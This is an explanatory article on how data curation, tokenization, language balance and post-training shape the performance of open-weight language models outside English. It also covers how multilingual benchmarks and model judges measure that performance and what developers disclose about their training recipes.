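# Data curation, language balance and post-training: what makes open-weight language models work outside English

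## Open-weight models, their training stages and what non-English robustness means

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. A model is open-weight if anyone can download and run its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Most open-weight models work best in English, but how much worse they perform in other languages varies widely. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) tested several small models on school-level mathematics problems in African languages. The paper's own model, from the company Cohere, solved 39.2% of them, Google's Gemma3-4B 17.6% and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B 6.25%. All three have roughly three to four billion parameters, so size can hardly explain the gap, and most of it must come from how their developers trained them.

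### How developers make a model

Tiny Aya covers 70 languages, and its report describes every stage of the work, which makes it a convenient example.

Developers first collect text, mostly from the web. The non-profit Common Crawl provides free copies of web pages, and its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion of them. Developers sort such pages by language, remove duplicates and junk, and score the rest for quality. They must then decide how strictly to filter each language. FineWeb-2, a public corpus of non-English web text, has 605 million Russian documents, so keeping only the best tenth still leaves plenty. The same rule would leave very little in a language that has little text to begin with. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss multilingual model, describes one solution. The team kept the top 10% or 33% of documents in 20 well-supplied languages and sampled all the others at random,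 so quality selection at that step helped only the languages that already had the most text.

The tokenizer cuts text into pieces called tokens, which come from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A common English word is usually one token, but a word in a script that the tokenizer's makers neglected may break into many, so the same sentence takes more computation and more of the model's limited input space. Developers build the vocabulary from a sample of text, and languages with a larger share of that sample get more whole words in the vocabulary. Salamanca and colleagues set these shares using both the amount of text available and groups of languages that share a family and a script. Their tokenizer then needed markedly fewer tokens for Khmer, Telugu and Gujarati than those of rival small models.

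Pretraining uses by far the most computing power. The network adjusts its parameters to predict each next token in the corpus. Tiny Aya's pretraining used 6 trillion tokens and 256 graphics processors. With a fixed number of training tokens, more Hindi means less English, so developers must choose a language balance, the division of those tokens among languages. They can follow the proportions of the web or use a sampling rule to make them more even.

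Towards the end of pretraining, many developers switch to a higher-quality data mixture and lower the learning rate. Salamanca and colleagues at Cohere call this phase the cooldown. They repeated the best datasets more often and added text written as instructions and answers. Because the best data is mostly in English, this phase can neglect small languages, so they made sure their mixture included all 70 languages.

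A model straight out of pretraining continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make it follow instructions and behave as intended. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it on example prompts paired with good answers. In preference training, they train it on judgements of which of several answers is better. Good examples are scarce outside English, so the Tiny Aya team translated prompts, had three larger models answer them in the target language, and had one of the three combine the strongest parts of the answers. Training on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation. The team also trained separate versions for groups of regions and merged the parameters of each with those of a version for all regions. English was still the largest language in every post-training mixture, because some of the datasets existed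 only in English.

### Open-weight and fully open

Tiny Aya is open-weight, but its pretraining corpus mixes public sources with proprietary ones. Outsiders can query the model in Yoruba, examine its internal workings or train it further. Without the full corpus, they cannot count how much Yoruba it was trained on, check whether test questions were already in its training text, or repeat the training with a different share of Yoruba to see what changes.

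A fully open model is an open-weight model whose developers also publish the training data, code and logs. Outsiders who can pay for the computing can then test how its training affected its performance. This matters here because the interesting claims are causal. Anyone can test whether an open-weight model is good at Yoruba, but if its training data is closed, the claim that it is good because of its tokenizer rests on the comparisons its developers chose to run and report.

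### What makes a language low-resource

Researchers usually call languages disadvantaged by these choices "low-resource", but they use the term loosely. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, searched the titles and abstracts of about 80,000 papers on language processing and found the label applied to 1,073 languages, which have from a few hundred to more than a billion speakers. Their index scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 by the corpora, models, tests, grammars, dictionaries and translated texts that exist for each. Nearly three-quarters score below 10, and only 2.4% score above 50.

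For training a language model the narrower sense is the useful one: a low-resource language has little usable digital text, whatever its number of speakers. The two numbers come apart dramatically. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, set speakers beside each language's share of the pages in a Common Crawl archive from early 2026:

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) |
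|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500+ | 41.06 |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15 |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049 |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003 |

Tamil has over a hundred times as many speakers as Basque but the same share of the crawl. Tagalog has a quarter of Icelandic's share, which Burkert and colleagues attribute to the Philippine web being mostly in English. At these shares, the 2.16 billion pages of the October crawl would include roughly 890 million in English, one million in Tamil and a little over 200,000 in Tagalog.

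Such figures are rough. According to the notes to Common Crawl's statistics on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, a program guesses the main language of each HTML page and can recognise 160 languages. There are no figures for the other eight thousand or so, and Burkert and colleagues think the program probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts. The crawl also covers only part of the web. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates in *www state of multilingualism* that only 20% of web pages are in English and 19% in Chinese, whereas Chinese makes up about 5% of the crawl. The crawl is still more useful for explaining how models behave, because so many developers train on it. But the gap suggests that the crawl underrepresents some languages relative to how much text exists in them.

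Thresholds for calling a language low-resource also differ. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.1% of the crawl, and Tamil, Urdu, Telugu and Swahili fall below it. Burkert and colleagues place Tamil in their middle tier, partly because of its institutional support. A language can also have plenty of data for one stage of training and little for another. In *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*, Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026) point to a Persian corpus of 72.9 billion tokens, enough for a good deal of pretraining, while Persian preference data and labelled text in specialist fields remain scarce.

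Across the languages that Burkert and colleagues tested, models' translation quality correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's crawl share, although the penalty for scarce text has been shrinking with successive model releases. The amount of text may not be the only cause, because languages with plenty of text also tend to get better tokenizers, cleaner data and more attention in post-training, and the correlation cannot separate these factors.

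### Average, floor and spread

Non-English robustness means how little a model's quality falls, and how reliably it answers in the user's language, when the prompt is not in English. Measuring it takes three quantities: the average quality across languages, the quality in the worst language (the floor), and the spread between languages, usually the standard deviation. An average alone can hide almost anything. The scores below are invented:

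| Language | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| German | 90 | 74 |
| Indonesian | 86 | 70 |
| Hindi | 80 | 66 |
| Swahili | 44 | 62 |
| Yoruba | 30 | 58 |
| Average | 66 | 66 |
| Floor | 30 | 58 |
| Standard deviation | 24.3 | 5.7 |

These models would rank equally on average, even though A is the better choice for a German speaker and would be close to useless for a Yoruba speaker.

On the full set of mathematics problems, in 35 languages, Qwen3-4B beats Tiny Aya on average, 60.9% to 52.8%. But its scores vary more across languages, with a standard deviation of 33.6 points against 11.7, and they collapse in the African languages. Which is the better multilingual model depends on whom the model is for. Salamanca and colleagues looked for a strong minimum as well as a strong average when choosing among merged versions, and they judged safety by both figures.

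Neither the floor nor the spread means much by itself. A model that scores only 20 in every language has no spread. The floor depends on which languages the testers include, since adding a language can lower it but never raise it. Comparing floors is therefore fair only across the same languages and tests.

### Transfer, interference and the curse of multilinguality

A model's quality in Tamil depends on more than its supply of Tamil text, because languages affect one another inside a shared network. Cross-lingual transfer is improvement in one language caused by training on another. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, found marked transfer between related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese. Transfer is also the reason to expect that training on a pivot language, a heavily represented language that is usually English, will improve the others. Interference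 is a loss of quality in one language caused by training on another.

Adding languages to a model of fixed size can lower its quality in each one. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues called this the curse of multilinguality in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019). They studied an older type of model, which learned to fill in missing words and could not hold a conversation, and tested whether it could tell if one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 training languages to 15 improved the results, especially for low-resource languages. Beyond 15, every language suffered, and average accuracy fell from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. The researchers attributed the decline to the same number of parameters serving more languages. In support of this, they found that a 30-language model could match the 7-language one once they widened the network. The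 100-language model still lagged, which they attributed to sharing a vocabulary of fixed size among all 100 languages.

Those models were small by present standards, and later work has made the curse look much less inevitable. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained 3-billion-parameter models on English plus 25 to 400 other languages. Every run included 40 billion tokens of English, so any harm to English had to come from crowding rather than from less English text. With the other languages in their natural proportions, the error in predicting unseen English text was the same at 400 languages as at 25. It rose by about 1% when the researchers evened out the proportions to give small languages a larger share.

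Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) proved in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* that the number of extra dimensions a network needs to represent the same concepts in many languages grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. About 30 extra dimensions would be enough for 7,000 languages, and current networks have thousands. The proof shows that such an arrangement of word meanings is possible, but training on scarce, noisy text may never find it. Still, the result suggests that weak performance outside English comes more from the data and training, which developers can change, than from the number of languages.

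### Kinds of evidence, from strongest to weakest

The cleanest way to learn whether one of these choices improves performance is an ablation, a controlled experiment in which researchers train several models that differ only in that choice. Foroutan and colleagues ran ablations of this kind. The weakness of the method is that training several models is expensive. Most of their models processed 100 billion tokens in training, a sixtieth of Tiny Aya's total, and an effect at that scale may fade or grow in a full-sized model.

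To fit a scaling law, researchers train many models of different sizes on different data mixtures, then fit a formula that predicts the error of models they have not trained. Longpre and colleagues used 774 runs, with models from 10 million to 8 billion parameters. The formula covers more cases than a single ablation, but it separates the effects of different factors only as well as its assumed form allows. It also predicts how well a model guesses the next token, which is not the same as whether a user gets a good answer.

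Models adapted from the same starting model share its pretraining, so any gain over that model in Swahili, for example, must come from the adaptation. It is harder to tell which part of the adaptation caused the gain, because developers often change the data, the tokenizer and the post-training together. A recipe that greatly improves one starting model's Swahili may also do little for another that was pretrained on more Swahili.

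Users can pick a model by comparing finished ones, but these comparisons are weak evidence about why one model performs better than another. Models from different companies differ in nearly everything, and the companies often don't disclose the relevant differences.

Developers' disclosures are the weakest evidence of what caused a result. A technical report can show that a team balanced its tokenizer and that its model did well, but not whether the model would have done just as well without the balancing. But disclosures are the only direct record of what developers do at full scale, and the best of them include ablations. Salamanca and colleagues, for instance, chose their settings from trial runs of 200 billion tokens, each changing one parameter.

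## How performance across languages is measured

A multilingual model's average score, lowest score and spread across languages are only as reliable as the individual test scores, which are usually least reliable in the languages with the least text. Some scores measure how well a model predicts text, some measure how often it correctly answers questions that have a definite right answer, and some are ratings that a second model gives the first model's writing.

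### Predicting text

The easiest measure to run requires no test questions. Researchers give a model text that was not in its training data and record the probability it assigns to each actual next token. Validation loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of that loss. A perplexity of 6 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

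These per-token figures depend on how the tokenizer cuts up the text, so researchers cannot use them to compare models with different tokenizers. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a sentence of 60 characters, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 36:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the sentence | 12 | 20 |
| Loss per token | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Perplexity per token | 20.1 | 6.0 |
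| Loss per character | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Perplexity per character | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Model B looks much better per token only because it spreads the same total over more tokens. A tokenizer that broke Khmer into tiny fragments could therefore make a model look good at Khmer. Dividing by the number of characters instead avoids this problem. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to compare its 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages with three other models. Per-character figures still can't be used to rank languages against one another, because a Chinese character carries far more information than a Latin letter.

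A model that predicts text better than another does not necessarily know more. TildeOpen had a lower per-character perplexity than Google's Gemma 2 in every language family, but Gemma 2 scored higher on questions from national school exams.

### Picking the right answer

Many standard tests, or benchmarks, offer a fixed set of answers. The simplest is MultiBLiMP, which uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, like "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so researchers can test a model without post-training. In Belebele, which covers 122 language variants, the model reads a short passage and picks one of four answers to a question about it. The passage contains the answer, so the test measures reading comprehension more than memorized knowledge.

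*Global MMLU* (2024) measures how well a model recalls facts. It is based on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 English exam questions in 57 subjects. One question is "What kind of animal is a peregrine?", with moose, cat, bird and fish as the options. Singh, Romanou and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the questions into 41 languages. Fourteen of these languages then got professional translations or corrections. In another 11, volunteers corrected a sample of at least 50 questions. The other 16, including Hausa, Igbo, Shona and Somali, have only machine translations.

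*INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) tests regional knowledge in 44 languages. One Spanish item, which would make no sense in translation, requires picking the word with the most syllables from *murciélago*, *aceitunitas*, *destruiditos* and *autobiografía*.

*Global PIQA* (2025), by more than 350 researchers, tests everyday common sense, such as whether to clean electronics with window cleaner or rubbing alcohol. It now covers 141 language varieties. One part has 100 two-option questions in each of 136 varieties. People drafted nearly all of them, and about 60% involve local food, customs or similar topics. Random guessing would get about half right. The other part has the same 103 four-option questions in 131 varieties, machine-translated and then checked by native speakers. This part allows direct comparison between languages, but some questions do not translate well. The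 team dropped one about sugar because at least 25 of the languages use the same verb for melting and dissolving. The samples are also small. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, the margin of error is about eight points either way, so a five-point lead in one language is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

### Producing an answer

GlobalMGSM is a set of school mathematics problems in 35 languages. Salamanca and colleagues at Cohere assembled it from several translation projects. In one problem, a leaking boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet that Julia rows. She rows 20 feet in 16 seconds and is 64 seconds from shore, so the boat will take on 16 litres. The model has to work through the problem in words, but a script can check the final number.

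A text can be translated well in many ways, so researchers score a model's output by comparing it with a human translation. Flores and WMT24++ supply the texts. ChrF measures overlap in sequences of one to six characters. If P is the share of the output's sequences that occur in the human version, and R is the share of the human version's sequences that occur in the output, the usual score is 5PR / (4P + R), which gives R more weight. A good translation that uses different words from the human version will therefore score badly. COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings of translations, can recognise a paraphrase, but it needs to have learned something about the language. Equally good translations can also get different COMET scores in different languages, so Bergmanis and colleagues had to set a separate threshold for each language pair when they used a version of COMET to filter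 training data.

For open-ended prompts, such as describing a morning routine from a two-year-old's perspective, developers usually have a strong language model judge the answers. The judge can choose the better of two answers, which yields a win rate, or grade one answer at a time. Salamanca and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade accuracy, instruction following, coherence and fluency from 1 to 7, then averaged the four grades and rescaled the result.

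These tests of writing are necessary because a model that chooses the right answers can still write badly. Bergmanis and colleagues had two professional editors per language mark the errors in Latvian and Estonian texts from three models. Gemma 2, which had done best on the knowledge questions, made almost 10 errors per 100 words in Latvian, compared with three for the European model EuroLLM and fewer than one for TildeOpen. The samples were only a few thousand words per model, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

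### What translation does to a test

*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) starts from the unexpected finding that strong models did worse in French than in Swahili on the original MGSM, a set of 250 problems that professionals translated from English into ten languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French.

Most of the gap came from mistakes in scoring and translation. The script that extracted the final number followed English conventions, so it read 2.000 as two, but in French that can mean two thousand. Some translations had also changed the problem. One English question was about how many girls are not in the scouts, and the German version left out the "not". Fixing the script raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points and fixing the questions added 8.4, which left its French score three questions behind its English score. The score of Gemma 3 27B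 in Bengali rose from 45.2% to 91.2%, largely because the old script could not read Bengali digits.

The corrections may inflate the models' scores somewhat, because the team looked for bad translations among questions that most strong models had failed, and retranslated or reworded them until models could solve them. Some gaps between languages still remained, especially for smaller models. OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS 20B scored 81.2% in Swahili and 99.6% in English. Salamanca and colleagues used the corrected questions in GlobalMGSM.

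*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much translation errors lower scores on three tests that DeepL translated into European languages. Language models marked the errors in 651 translated questions, and the researchers compared how eight other models answered each question in English and in translation. An error was associated with a 6 to 8 percentage point lower chance of a correct answer, after controlling for the language, the test, the model and whether that model could solve the English original. By GPT-5.2's marking, 63% of the translated observations involved an error, which corresponds to an overall loss of about 4.3 points. The ranking of models barely changed when the researchers estimated what each would have scored without errors.

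The study is correlational, and GPT-5.2's markings agreed only moderately with those of professional translators. If the study's findings are roughly right, bad translation distorts comparisons between languages more than comparisons between models. This is a serious problem for measuring non-English robustness, which requires comparing languages.

Translation can also make a test easier. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes how translating a question separately from its options can give away the answer through grammatical gender. If a French question ends in "une", for example, only a feminine noun will fit.

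Even a perfect translation of a test keeps the content of the original. Singh and colleagues had annotators review 2,850 MMLU questions and found that 28% depended on knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that needed regional knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. The researchers then ranked 14 models from 2024 on the culturally sensitive questions and on the rest, and compared each ranking with the one for all 2,850 questions. An average of 5.7 models per language changed rank on the sensitive questions, compared with 3.4 on the rest.

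Some of that difference is probably an artefact. The sensitive set has only 792 questions, so its rankings are noisier, while the other set makes up 72% of the full sample, so its rankings are bound to resemble the full sample's. More than half of the sensitive questions are in the humanities, compared with a tenth of the others, so a model could also move up because it is good at history rather than at American culture.

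TildeOpen and two other European models scored within 1.4 points of one another on translated MMLU, but TildeOpen led the other two by about four points on national exams in their original languages. Bergmanis and colleagues suggest that the other two models were fitted to American topics or that they struggled with text that wasn't translated from English. The scores don't show which explanation is right.

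### Models as judges

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five models as judges by giving them reference answers to the same tasks in different languages, up to 20 per task and 25 in all. The answers were meant to be correct, so a perfect judge would have accepted every one. On school mathematics, the judges accepted between 56% and 85%. Some of the rejections may have been justified, because the mathematics problems came from MGSM before its translations were corrected.

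The researchers also measured whether a judge's verdict stayed the same from one language to the next, using Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures how consistent a judge model's verdicts are across languages, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The average kappa was about 0.3, and agreement was worst in low-resource languages. A low kappa can be misleading when a judge accepts almost everything, because chance agreement is then very high. On a reading test, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of answers and had a kappa of only 0.14, but those figures imply that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. The mathematics results are more worrying, because the same calculation gives a match of only 60% for Aya Expanse, an earlier multilingual model from Cohere.

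All five of those judges are now old. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested seven judges, including GPT-5.1, on questions with one right and one wrong answer in 15 languages. The judges did best in European languages and worst in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of them were close to guessing. When only one answer was in English, most judges favoured it if the question was also in English. If the question was in the other language, the direction of the bias varied by judge. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) proposes checking for this bias by translating an English answer into Chinese and asking the judge to compare the two versions, which a fair judge should usually rate as a tie.

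Researchers often don't check model judges in the languages where checking matters most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual work. Twenty-three compared the judge with human ratings or known answers in at least one language, sometimes only English. Eight neither made such a comparison nor tested the judge's consistency, and three of those eight used the judge on low-resource languages.

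Win rates are also hard to interpret because they depend on the opponent. Early in development, Tiny Aya won more than 90% of its Welsh comparisons with Gemma3-4B. According to Salamanca and colleagues, this was because it could produce Welsh text at all, whatever the quality. Gemma's answers might even have been more accurate. The Welsh result raised the average win rate but didn't show how good Tiny Aya's Welsh was compared with its English, so the team switched to grading answers individually. This removes the dependence on the opponent, but a judge that knows little Yoruba will still grade Yoruba fluency poorly.

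### Answering in the right language

Language confusion means answering wholly or partly in a language the user did not ask for. The usual measure is the line-level pass rate, the share of answers in which every line is in the expected language. Salamanca and colleagues checked the lines with FastText, a small program that predicts the language of a text.

FastText's mistakes become errors in the measure. The program has little text to judge by in short lines, and it can easily mix up close relatives such as Danish and Norwegian. It will probably miss a single English word in a Hindi line. All six models that the Cohere team tested had lower pass rates on a prompt set heavy in programming and mathematics than on general prompts, which may partly reflect lines of code and technical terms rather than real confusion. The team averaged only over the languages FastText supports, so the published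 average can miss those where confusion is hardest to detect. The measure also checks only which language a line is in, so fluent nonsense in the right language passes.

### Languages nobody tests

Developers often train on more languages than they test. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 119 languages and dialects, but according to Salamanca and colleagues its evaluations covered only 65. Google advertises support for more than 140 languages in Gemma 3, but the Cohere team could not find out which ones. Cohere tested its own model, Tiny Aya, on open-ended writing in 66 languages but on mathematics in only 35.

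Tests that cover more languages include some in which even the best models do little better than guessing. *Global PIQA* has four-option questions in Ekpeye, a language of Nigeria. The best score on these from any model, open or closed, was 33%, while guessing would give 25%.

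## What developers have disclosed about their training recipes

Few developers of open-weight models publish how much of their training text is in each language. Meta did so for Llama 2 in 2023, and *MEXA* (2024), a study of how English-centred models handle other languages, reproduces part of the breakdown. English made up 89.70% of the pretraining data and Ukrainian 0.07%. OpenAI had earlier reported that more than 92% of GPT-3's training text was English. *MEXA* treats Llama 2 as an exception, and the *Apertus* team wrote in 2025 that open-weight developers often reveal very little about their data beyond the number of tokens. Some developers have since released their training data, while others have published only one vague sentence about languages.

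### Nine recipes side by side

The table below covers nine model families released since 2025. Google described two of them in *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Alibaba described Qwen3 in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) and introduced Qwen3.5 with a press announcement and a model card, the short description that developers post with a model's files. The vocabulary size for Qwen3.5 comes from a news item, Digital Watch's *Qwen3.5 debuts with hybrid architecture and expanded multimodal capabilities*. A group of European universities and companies developed EuroLLM-22B and documented it in *EuroLLM-22B* (2026). Prelude 9B is the first model from OpenEuroLLM, a consortium that the European Union co-funds, and its entries come from the launch announcement, *Prelude 9B*.

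"Not stated" means that the developer's description of the pretraining data has no such figure or rule.

| Model | Languages | Training tokens | Non-English share | Sampling rule | Vocabulary | Post-training | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 140+ | 2 to 14 trillion, by model size | Not stated | "Inspired by" UniMax | 262,000 | Distillation, reinforcement learning | Weights |
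| Gemma 4 | 140+ | Not stated | Not stated | "Similar" pretraining to Gemma 3 | 262,000 | As Gemma 3, plus a reasoning mode | Weights |
| Qwen3 | 119 | 36 trillion | Not stated | Mixture tuned per document | 151,669 | SFT, reinforcement learning; distillation for small models | Weights |
| Qwen3.5 | 201 | "Trillions" | Not stated | Not stated | 250,000 | Reinforcement learning | Weights |
| Apertus | 1,811 | 15 trillion | About 40% | Natural distribution | 131,072 | SFT and preference training, 149 languages | Weights, data scripts, code, checkpoints |
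| EuroLLM-22B | 35 | 4 trillion | 45% to 60% by phase (9B version) | Fixed English share, the rest by text available | 128,000 | SFT, 60% English | Weights, web data, SFT data, code |
| TildeOpen | 34 | 2 trillion | 62% | Repeats scarce text; alternates even and natural shares | 131,072 | Base model | Weights, table of tokens per language |
| Tiny Aya | 70 | 6 trillion | Not stated | Small languages balanced by family and script | 262,000 | SFT, light preference training, merging | Weights |
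| Prelude 9B | 35 | About 10 trillion | 20% | Not stated | 256,000 | Base model at launch | Weights, data, code, logs |

### Counting languages

The language counts range from 34 to 1,811, but they don't all measure the same thing. The Apertus figure includes every language in FineWeb-2, the public web corpus, however little text it has there, while the team used 149 languages in post-training. Google's model card for Gemma 4 lists 140 or more languages in the pretraining data and 35 or more that the model supports "out of the box". SmolLM3, a small open model that Salamanca and colleagues compared with their own, supports only six European languages, but its count is probably closer to what a user means by support.

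Alibaba says Qwen3.5 supports 201 languages and dialects, up from 119, and gives Hawaiian, Fijian and "Niger-Congo languages" as examples of the additions. Niger-Congo is a family of well over a thousand languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, so the phrase does little to show which ones were added. Alibaba also doesn't say how much text any of the languages contributed, so a listed language could have supplied anywhere from a few hundred web pages to billions of tokens.

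### Shares and amounts

OpenEuroLLM trained Prelude 9B on about 10 trillion tokens, of which 80% were English, mathematics and code. That leaves about 2 trillion for the 34 other languages, an average of about 59 billion each.

EuroLLM's split looks far more generous. Martins, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *EuroLLM-9B*, describe three phases of pretraining:

| Phase | Tokens | English | Code and mathematics | Other languages |
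|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 trillion | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| 2 | 400 billion | 32.5% | 7% | 60.5% |
| 3 | 40 billion | 32.5% | 23% | 44.5% |

Over the whole run, the other 34 languages received about 1.9 trillion tokens, or 55 billion each on average. The two models are almost the same size and were trained on almost the same amount of text in languages other than English, but that text made up 20% of Prelude's training data and 47% of the other model's. Prelude's extra 6 trillion tokens were almost entirely English, mathematics and code.

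It is unclear whether a language's share of the training data or its total amount of text matters more. A model presumably learns more Latvian from more Latvian text, whatever else it is trained on. But a model trained on four tokens of English, code or mathematics for every token in another language might retain less of the Latvian it learned, because of interference. Comparing the Latvian of Prelude and EuroLLM would not settle this, because the models also differ in tokenizer and text sources. Prelude's vocabulary is twice the size of EuroLLM's and probably splits words into fewer pieces, so its 59 billion tokens may hold more text.

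The same arithmetic is possible for two more models:

| Model | All tokens | Other languages | Share | Average per language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | 4.0 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 47% | 55 billion |
| Prelude 9B | 10 trillion | 2.0 trillion | 20% | 59 billion |
| TildeOpen | 2.0 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 62% | 38 billion |
| Apertus 70B | 15 trillion | 5.8 trillion | 38% | 3 billion |

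The TildeOpen row leaves out 71 billion tokens of translated sentence pairs. The Apertus row assumes the team drew on its sources in proportion to the sizes it lists for each training stage.

TildeOpen has by far the highest share of non-English text but a lower average per language than Prelude, because its developers had a smaller token budget. Apertus has the most non-English text but the lowest average, because that text covers 1,810 languages.

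### What the averages hide

These models' training data is not split evenly across languages. Bergmanis and colleagues, who built TildeOpen, broke down EuroLLM's allocation as 50% for English, 27% for German, French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese combined, 14% for six large languages such as Chinese and Russian, and 9% for the remaining 23 languages. The figures are only approximate, because they add up to 100% and leave no room for code. By this breakdown, the five large Western European languages averaged about 14 times as many tokens each as the 23 languages in the last group, which averaged roughly 16 billion each.

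Developers also run short of text in small languages. After filtering, Bergmanis and colleagues had 0.5 billion tokens of Maltese and 0.3 billion of Irish. They repeated scarce text up to about two and a half times, which brought Maltese to 1.1 billion tokens, but German still had 160 times as much. A developer with the same supply would have to repeat every Maltese document more than a hundred times to reach Prelude's average of 59 billion tokens.

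One way around the shortage is to translate text. Prelude's sources include a corpus of about a trillion tokens, machine-translated into 36 languages and described in *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026). The corpus is large enough to have supplied much of Prelude's 2 trillion non-English tokens, though the announcement doesn't give the proportion. If the proportion is high, much of the model's Latvian or Maltese training text is machine-translated, and 59 billion tokens of such text may be less useful than the same number written by people.

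TildeOpen's developers repeated their scarce Maltese data, while the Apertus team left most of its Maltese out of each training stage. Apertus's quality filter had shrunk the 20 largest languages, so the team cut every other language by the same fraction, to a third and later to a tenth, to preserve the natural proportions. The team does not present this as a choice about small languages, and outsiders can see it only because the team published the whole recipe.

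### The end of pretraining

Developers also differ on which languages to favour late in pretraining. Martins and colleagues raised the share of languages other than English from 45% to 60.5% in the second phase, then lowered it in the short third phase to make room for mathematics and code. Bergmanis and colleagues spent the last quarter of training on a more even mixture of languages. In Apertus, multilingual web text fell from about 41% of the mixture in the first stage to about 33% in the last, because the team cut it more sharply than the English text.

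Martins and colleagues measured particularly large gains in their second phase. These gains may not be evidence for the first approach, because the team also lowered the learning rate and tightened the quality filter in that phase, and either change alone would be expected to help.

The Qwen team trained Qwen3 on more than 30 trillion tokens of general text, then on about 5 trillion higher-quality tokens with more science, code, reasoning and synthetic text. They mention the 119 languages only when describing the first stage. It is unknown whether they kept all of them in the later stages, as Salamanca and colleagues did with Tiny Aya's 70.

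### What Google and Alibaba leave out

Google says in its Gemma 3 report that it increased the amount of multilingual text, both ordinary documents and translated pairs, and handled the imbalance between languages with "a strategy inspired by Chung et al. (2023)". That paper introduced UniMax, a rule that gives languages equal token budgets but caps how often any language's text is repeated. If Google had applied UniMax exactly, English would have received no more tokens than German or Russian, provided those languages had enough text to fill their budgets. Google doesn't say how closely it followed UniMax, where it set the cap, or what share of the tokens each language received.

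Google used distillation in both pretraining and post-training for Gemma 3, so even a full list of language shares would not fully describe how the model was trained. For each token of text, a teacher model supplied probabilities for the possible next tokens, Google sampled 256 of them, and Gemma learned to match them. What Gemma learned from a Tamil sentence therefore depended partly on how well the teacher had learned Tamil. Google has not published the language balance of the teacher's training data either.

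Google has disclosed less about Gemma 4. In the technical report, it writes that it followed a pretraining procedure similar to Gemma 3's and used a diverse collection of web documents, code, images and audio with a cutoff of January 2025. It gives no token count. Google also published a *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), because European Union law requires developers of general-purpose models to summarise their training content. The official form offers three size bands for text, the middle one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. In the box for linguistic characteristics, Google wrote that its models work with a breadth of languages, including the official languages of the EU, "representative of the internet in general".

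Read literally, that phrase conflicts with the Gemma 3 report, because UniMax is meant to make the mixture less like the internet. Google may have dropped UniMax, or it may only have meant that the range of languages is wide. AIAL, a research group in Ireland that grades these summaries, gave this one 59.54% for transparency in *gemma 4*. The summary lost points mostly because Google answered in general terms where the form requires detail.

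Alibaba's Qwen team disclosed more about its method. It built a multilingual labelling system and used it to annotate more than 30 trillion tokens for educational value, field, domain and safety, among other things. Earlier work had adjusted the training mixture by choosing how much to take from each source, but the Qwen team used the labels to adjust it document by document, after extensive tests on small stand-in models. The labels it names do not include language, and its account of the data gives neither the test results nor the share of any of the 119 languages.

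The Qwen3 team also does not disclose the languages of its synthetic text. It used earlier Qwen models to extract and clean up text from PDF documents, and to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, question-and-answer pairs, instructions and code. If most of that text was in English and Chinese, the other 117 languages made up a smaller share of the 36 trillion training tokens than the reported coverage of 119 languages suggests.

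### What outsiders can check

The Apertus team published scripts that rebuild its corpus, along with the training code and checkpoints saved during the run. It also documented that it dropped pages from websites whose owners had since opted out of AI crawling. This removed about 8% of the English tokens but only 4% of the multilingual ones, which slightly shifted the balance away from English. The team filtered toxic text in only nine languages, all of them large.

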